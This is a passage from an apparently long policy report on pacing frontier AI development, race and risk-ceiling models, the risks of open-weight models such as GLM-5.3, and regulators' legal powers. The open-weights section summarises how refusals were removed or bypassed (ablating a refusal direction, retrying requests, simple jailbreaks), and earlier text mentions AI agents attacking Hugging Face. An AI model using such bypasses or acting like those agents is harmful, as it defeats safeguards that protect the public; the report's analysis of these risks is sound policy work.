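
These results depend on the assumption that people learn about the harm at the same speed however few industries use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens if they learn from use instead. For example, nobody can find out how AI tutors affect children's education unless some children use them. When people learn this way, slow adoption also slows learning, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

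Which assumption is right depends on the harm. A trial in 50 schools might teach officials nearly as much about AI tutors as a national launch would, and the schools could stop using them. A laboratory can test whether a model writes working cyberattacks before anyone outside has access. Gans's argument is weakest for existential risk, because the use that proved the danger might also cause the disaster.

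### The pacing proposals of 2026

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

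Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he believes another year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. This is a version of Gans's point, since researchers had to build capable systems before they could learn from them.

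He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Companies would keep training new models throughout.

In November, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, so he does not join calls to prohibit superintelligence.

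Anthropic has an interest in slowing development because it is one of the leading companies, and a limit on everyone's speed would make it harder for others to overtake it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this support a rare moment of agreement between competitors. Companies can agree without giving up revenue, so Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators and its six-week delay are better evidence that it means what it says.

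The most detailed proposals came in August, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It gives four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

| Option | Example | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That nobody is training new models | It leaves no computing power for safety research |
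| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computers | It gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | What each model is working on | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | No company may cause more than a 1% existential risk per month | Estimates by outside assessors | Companies could put pressure on the assessors, and governments could abuse their power |

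Inspectors enforcing the minimum share for safety would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because much research does both. Requiring companies to publish the results solves this problem, because a company has little reason to use that share to get ahead if its competitors would benefit too.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best option, if officials can run it well, is a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe in a given period. The example ceiling of 1% a month is still very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42%.

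The project's team would pace AI development aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would do much good, but all of them would start moderate trials now.

### A ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will be too short for a foreign rival to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out under what conditions a government could keep both promises. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

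In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities, and safety research. At full speed it gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous:

monthly risk = (risk from the model in use + risk from building a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

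Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the risk. Slowing down alone does not reduce the risk, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that stretched development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan's scenario runs from when AI automates software engineering to when it beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows 12 more months, and the ceiling on the combined risk from three companies is about 4.9% a month.

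Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months even if all computing power went to safety research, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. Development can last 30 months at most. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, regulators cannot keep both promises under any policy.

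In practice the company also has to build the models. Gan's main policy puts all computing power into safety research for a year and then follows the original development path one year late. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so the same capabilities research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. That figure looks small because services become much more valuable later, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without sales. If regulators could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a milder policy would also leave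 a risk of 8%, and customers would lose only 4.1% of that value.

As Gan says, the inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of delay all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project also guessed that a risk ceiling would reduce the risk to about 40%, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce the same figure. The model therefore can't show that pacing would cut the real risk from 75% to 8%, but a government can use it to work out what it would need to know before making the two promises.

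Gan also assumes that lessons from early models still protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became outdated and safety research meanwhile became three times as productive, the best time to start a 12-month pause would move from the beginning to about the ninth month.

### When rivals keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its market to competitors who don't. A second paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a race between three companies. Arriving early improves a company's chance of leading the market. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company considers only its own losses.

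A racing company will therefore accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three companies would require if they decided together. These are the results:

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops its research on capabilities | Differs by company | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

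When one company almost stops, the other two cut their capabilities research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Its slowdown achieves just 27% of what the common rule would. A shared voluntary pledge would fail too, because each company would gain by breaking it.

This is a serious argument against relying on a single responsible company. But Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model is not independent proof that they do. The 75% risk is also an assumption. If the risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, still a large improvement but a much smaller one. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model would explain such a fast race.

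Better safety practices may not be enough either. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chip maker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would all race faster and the risk would still be about 54%, compared with about 4% if they devoted the same share under a common rule.

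More competitors make restraint harder. Gan cites a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which companies favour speed more when the same resources are divided among more of them. In Gan's own model, which holds the danger from each company fixed, adding companies can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises.

Fudenberg and Koh are somewhat more hopeful about rivals. In their model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and both risk losing all their future profits whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back without government intervention if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes it easier for them to hold back.

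Secrecy makes slowing down harder, because a firm with hidden capabilities can build up a large lead before its rival responds. This is a good reason to want embedded evaluators even if nobody has agreed on a speed limit. The firms in this model know how dangerous their systems are, but real executives disagree about that, and one who thinks the danger is small will race.

People may also take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. A simple game is weak evidence about large companies or governments, but it suggests that a country with a comfortable lead should worry about how its rival will try to catch up.

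### Spending a lead or making a deal

China is the rival that worries American officials most. A common rule for American companies would solve the problem of competition at home but leave Chinese companies free to continue.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up. In August it estimated that lead at four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. If China got too close, American companies could speed up again.

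Racing also protects the American lead less than it seems to, since US companies can't reliably stop a foreign government from stealing their models. The AI Futures Project thinks a slower pace could even leave the United States further ahead if companies used the time to improve security.

This argument depends on a lead that is hard to measure and may be shrinking. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. His comparison leaves out the stronger models that companies have not released. Even so, a government that plans to use up a year of its lead should first be fairly sure that the lead is at least that long.

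Another option is to extend the lead over China first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes this to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. But China might respond by racing harder.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, but years or even decades through an international deal that includes China. The difficulty is making sure that both sides comply. Within one country, inspectors could work inside each company and interview whistle-blowers. To verify a deal between governments, they would also need equipment to monitor data centres and a way to find secret ones. This equipment needs more development, so governments that might want a deal later have to start work on it now.

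If a deal to slow AI development collapsed after countries had left large numbers of chips unused, they could use all of them at once, and AI would advance very quickly. To guard against this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040*, in which the two sides could destroy each other's computing power. That might deter cheating, but it would add a new source of conflict between nuclear powers.

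*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. Ord expects the dangers to become more obvious as AI improves, so today's scepticism may not last. This is plausible if progress is gradual. If AI suddenly begins to improve itself much faster, leaders might have little time to negotiate and be strongly tempted to use their advantage.

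According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports, which China may see as a contradiction. Even cooperation among American companies faces legal obstacles, and a group of customers has already sued several of them over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

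### The people who die waiting

Nick Bostrom's earlier work gave so much weight to future generations that even very long delays seemed a minor loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive and reaches a different conclusion. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

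In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is so high mainly because 1,400 is such a large number. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would be one in three. As in Jones's growth model, the answer depends mostly on how much longer people would live. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but hardly any pacing proposals would rule it out permanently.

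Bostrom finds that a delay is often worthwhile when safety improves during the wait. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a very powerful system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. The length of the pause should depend on test results.

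Bostrom's plan differs from Gan's main scenario, where an early pause works best because its lessons protect people from every later model. Neither Bostrom nor Gan has measured how fast safety research would progress at each stage. Bostrom's plan also requires leaders to stop just when they have the most to gain by continuing. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if a slowdown is postponed, a government could change its mind or recognise the critical moment too late.

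About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would span about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them from its first day, which is a very generous assumption, the delay would in expectation save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's model uses a higher death rate, one in 40 a year, which raises this threshold to at most 2.5 points. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's estimates would easily accept a year's delay, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% could not justify it this way, because the delay could reduce the risk by at most 0.5 points.

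Delay would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have less time to wait, while healthy young people have more to lose from a disaster. A regulator who gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour moving faster than one who treats everyone alike.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration. The reply there was that the paper examines one moral view without endorsing it as correct.

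Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help. Companies might move their work to less careful countries, or governments might continue it in military projects. A temporary pause could become permanent. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by setting an end date and naming the safety work that companies must finish by then, but an end date won't stop a rival abroad from continuing development.

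## Whether the weights of capable models should be published

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, whereas regulators can lift or extend a pause. Open-weight models are therefore the hardest case for anyone who hopes to correct mistakes as they appear. They also free the people who hold the weights from depending on the developer's goodwill, which no hosted model can do.

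### Why publication is final

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, close suspicious accounts, fix a safeguard when someone bypasses it, and shut the model down as a last resort. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users can undo that training. In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Attackers often don't need that much technical skill. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese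 open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Developers also can't watch how people use a published model. A company that notices a customer planning an attack can close the account and warn the target, but a gang running the model on its own computers leaves the developer no record.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of models from the start may work better. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, though they could use it if someone put it in the prompt. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because a model that learns to write good software also learns much of what hacking requires.

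### What people gain from open weights

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for local control of AI models in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand planning the next day's protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack a bank card that the company would accept. With a downloaded model, she can plan the protest privately on her own laptop.

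The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, and Gladstein has seen activists build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. But Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need. The most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). For now, a rule that covered only the largest models would take little from dissidents using laptops, though that could change as small models improve.

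Open-weight models are also cheap. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Hospitals, start-ups and criminals can all make similar savings.

Independent researchers need the weights for some safety work, such as studying a model's internal activity. Businesses that have downloaded a model can also keep using it if its developer withdraws it. In June, every Anthropic customer lost Fable 5 because of an order about foreigners, but no such order could have switched off a copy in a customer's own data centre.

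Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A few companies can't dictate prices or decide who gets access if anyone can run a model nearly as good as theirs. This is close to the common-good case for sharing access. However, only rich developers can train the models, and they can stop publishing new ones at any time.

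### The letter and the reply

In July 2026 a Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. In response, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land reported that 77 organisations had signed within three days of its publication on 24 July. More than 200 eventually signed, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM.

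The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses first. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

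They also compare open-weight models with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. But people who run open-source software want the latest fix because a flaw exposes them to attack, while someone who misuses a model doesn't want a safer version and can keep the old one.

Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models were a public good if they lacked dangerous capabilities. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

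Amodei disputes that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. He would use tests to decide whether a particular open model is too dangerous.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Gladstein reports that it has acquired Hugging Face, a website where people download the models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run open-weight models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they could not afford to train. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never published an open-weight one, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Masnick thinks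 Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open models good. The Next Web noted that Kai-Fu Lee, who drew attention to Anthropic's absence from the letter, founded a Chinese company that makes open models.

OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed only after people noticed that they hadn't. A few weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models and acknowledged that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition. That counts in his favour, since his own company would be protected too.

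### The case of GLM-5.3

Brockman was responding to GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had announced in mid-August. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the company's own count, the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights on 25 August.

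On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

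Anthropic benefits if a cheaper competitor looks dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, Fasano and colleagues note. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

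These tests measure the model's capabilities rather than how people have used it. By 6 October nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models whose newsletter signed the July letter. This is mildly reassuring, but attackers seldom name their tools, and running a model on a private computer leaves little evidence for investigators.

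Later that month, people in the industry coined "Black October" for a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws. Lambert (2026) then asked, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, whether he had underrated the danger. But flaws can be disclosed without being used in attacks, and defenders using closed models may have found many of these. Lambert thought the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working".

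### Marginal risk

The strongest argument for publishing a model like GLM-5.3 is often that attackers already have something similar. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. If the recipe for a poison is in a library book, a model that repeats it adds very little risk. Judging releases by their marginal risk is fair, because critics then can't blame open models for crimes that people could have committed without them.

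In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, compared open-weight models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. This was reasonable at the time, almost two years before Mythos Preview.

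OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The modified model still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it added only slightly to what other open models could do. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

Judging models by marginal risk works much less well over a series of releases. If regulators allow any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, each release becomes the baseline for the next. The danger can then more than double after eight releases and grow almost tenfold after 24, even though every release stayed within the limit.

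The baseline rose quickly in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed it in July, and GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. The developer of each new model could point to a recent one that was nearly as capable.

A regulator can guard against this by also measuring the total increase in risk since a fixed date. The baseline should include only what attackers can get. Vetted defenders had access to Mythos Preview from April but criminals did not, so its existence did not justify publishing an equally capable model. But a fixed baseline can't undo past releases. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, blocking a slightly weaker model prevents almost no harm, even if the total risk is already too high.

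### How far open models lag behind

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. In July, AISI estimated it by pairing each open model with an earlier closed model that had similar results and counting the months between their releases.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has far more of them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

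Other groups got different answers. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models in July, on hacking and overall. The research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October. Raschka's December estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, came from general benchmark scores.

| Source | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
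| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

The figures differ partly because the groups tested different things. Raschka's figure of three months is for general ability, and a model can be close to the frontier in mathematics but further behind in hacking.

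How far open models lag also depends on when the lag is measured. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its July figures could not predict when open models would match them. After a jump like that, the lag grows every month until an open model catches up, and then suddenly shrinks.

Developers can also prepare a model for a particular test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That was higher than the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so GLM-5.3 showed no lag on that benchmark. But Axios reported that it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack.

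Some attackers are further behind than any of these figures suggest. Lambert argued, in a post summarised by 4o4-ai, that weights alone don't supply the computing power and tools needed to use a model well. A small gang would lack these, but a foreign intelligence service would have both.

### What a few months are worth

Defenders can use the lag to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws. Those organisations had about four and a half months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But the software's maker then has to write a repair for each flaw, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

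Suppose it takes two months to find a flaw and write the repair. A fast group of organisations then updates half its remaining unprotected computers every month. A slow group, such as hospitals with equipment they can't easily switch off, updates half every three months. The table shows how many computers are still unprotected when attackers get an open model that can find the flaw.

| Lag | Fast group | Slow group |
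|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
| 7 months | 3% | 31% |
| 10 months | 0.4% | 16% |

Three extra months are very valuable here, but they don't protect everyone. Some old devices never receive updates. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers organisations that are slow to install it, even before an open model arrives. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the backlog will take up much of the time the lag provides.

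A head start of a few months helps defenders far less against a biological weapon. If Amodei is right that defence would take years, a model that could help someone make such a weapon should not be published merely because defenders have had four months to prepare.

### Staged release and testing

Z.ai gave its partners access to GLM-5.3 about two weeks before everyone else. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote an observer who saw this as a sign that Chinese companies are managing open-weight risk in more sophisticated ways. The delay was better than immediate publication, but two weeks was not nearly enough time to fix thousands of flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before they disclose it. Staged release also does little good unless the developer is willing to cancel the last stage if the earlier ones go badly.

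Testing before publication could give a developer reason to cancel the release. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because tests of the original model are weak evidence of what an attacker's modified version could do. They should also leave a margin for error, because people may later give the model better tools or more training, and the developer can't withdraw the published weights if the model then becomes dangerous.

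Liability is a weaker limit for open weights than for hosted models. Victims may never learn which model an attacker used, and a court would have to divide the blame among the original developer, whoever removed the safeguards, and the attacker. Strict liability could also stop a university from publishing a harmless model while having little effect on a foreign company with no assets in the victim's country.

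### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules. The developer of a general-purpose model can skip certain technical documentation by publishing the weights, along with information on the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public. This limit is sensible because it spares small projects and covers the models most likely to be dangerous. But a developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers, so nearly all of the useful work on an open model's risks has to happen before publication.

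A model's licence can also affect whether it qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to licences that restrict users above a certain scale. GLM-5.3's licence is almost as permissive as the standard MIT licence, except for a clause that applies above $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A clause like this could disqualify a model even below the systemic-risk threshold.

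### Export controls and bans on use

American export controls can stop a company from sending secret weights abroad, but they generally don't apply to information that is already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the supply of advanced chips, which Chinese companies need to train their next models.

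Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. If so, chip controls could lengthen the lag more than any rule about publication. They would not affect models people have already downloaded, and they give China a reason to make better chips of its own.

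A ban on using Chinese models would be a poor way to prevent attacks because, as Amodei notes, bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It makes more sense as protection against models that might contain hidden weaknesses or leave important systems dependent on a foreign supplier. The Record reported that in November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese open models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would be much narrower than a general ban. A shop, for example, could still use a cheap Chinese model to answer its email.

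In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also have to be consistent with court rulings that treat some code as speech, though it is unclear how far those rulings protect weights.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months behind. An American rule against publishing models like Ergo would hardly hinder attackers, who could download the better Chinese model, but it would deprive American researchers and small companies of a domestic alternative.

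A rule for the most capable closed models would be different. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published its best model, the lag would immediately fall to zero and defenders would lose their head start. A national rule against doing so without thorough testing would therefore preserve that head start even if China never adopted it. The rule would also impose little burden on them today, because none of the three companies publishes its best models.

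Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should build safer open models of its own. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met targets for performance and safety. Hedlin also thinks the United States would negotiate more credibly with China over open models if it had capable ones of its own to restrict. Otherwise its proposals could look like an excuse to hold back China's industry.

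Safer American models could win over hospitals and businesses, and developers elsewhere might copy their safeguards. But an attacker will choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack, so one careless developer can undo much of the benefit. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers make highly capable open-weight models. Only the Chinese government can restrain all of them.

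### Openness and control in Chinese policy

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July that countries must "encourage open source and openness". In the same speech, he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who took the remark about openness as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Chinese regulations also give equal emphasis to development and security, but Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

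The Chinese government could stop domestic companies from publishing weights, so it has presumably judged the risk of past releases acceptable. Publishing weights puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and helps start-ups attract investors and staff. It also lets customers run the models on their own machines, which helps Chinese companies because American chip controls leave them short of computing power.

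Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown. Chinese officials already require people to verify their identity online, and they monitor the platforms where someone could reach a large audience. This weakens Gladstein's argument, at least in China, because a private assistant can help write a protest plan but can't safely deliver it to thousands of people. Such an assistant may help more in countries with weaker surveillance.

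Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely trigger. When he wrote in mid-August, American and British testers still rated the hacking abilities of Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights eight days later, so officials evidently accepted that risk as well.

Official language has since become more cautious. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and China's economic planning agency promised safety standards covering the life cycle of AI systems. Chinese companies have nevertheless continued to publish capable models. If criminals used one to cripple a Chinese bank, Beijing could forbid further releases but, like Washington, could not recall a model that had already been published.

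## What the law lets regulators stop, and who decides

Officials can hold back a model only if a law gives them the power. The European Union can order a dangerous model off its market, and China can suspend an AI service. American states are mostly limited to making developers publish safety plans and report accidents. The United States has no federal statute written for frontier models, so the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June rested on export law.

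The table compares the main rules that legislatures or agencies have adopted.

| Rule | What triggers it | Burden of proof | Strongest power | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training, or designation by the Commission | The developer must assess its risks, and the Commission must substantiate its concerns | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | EU courts |
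| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The state must prove a violation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | State courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The state must prove a violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | State courts |
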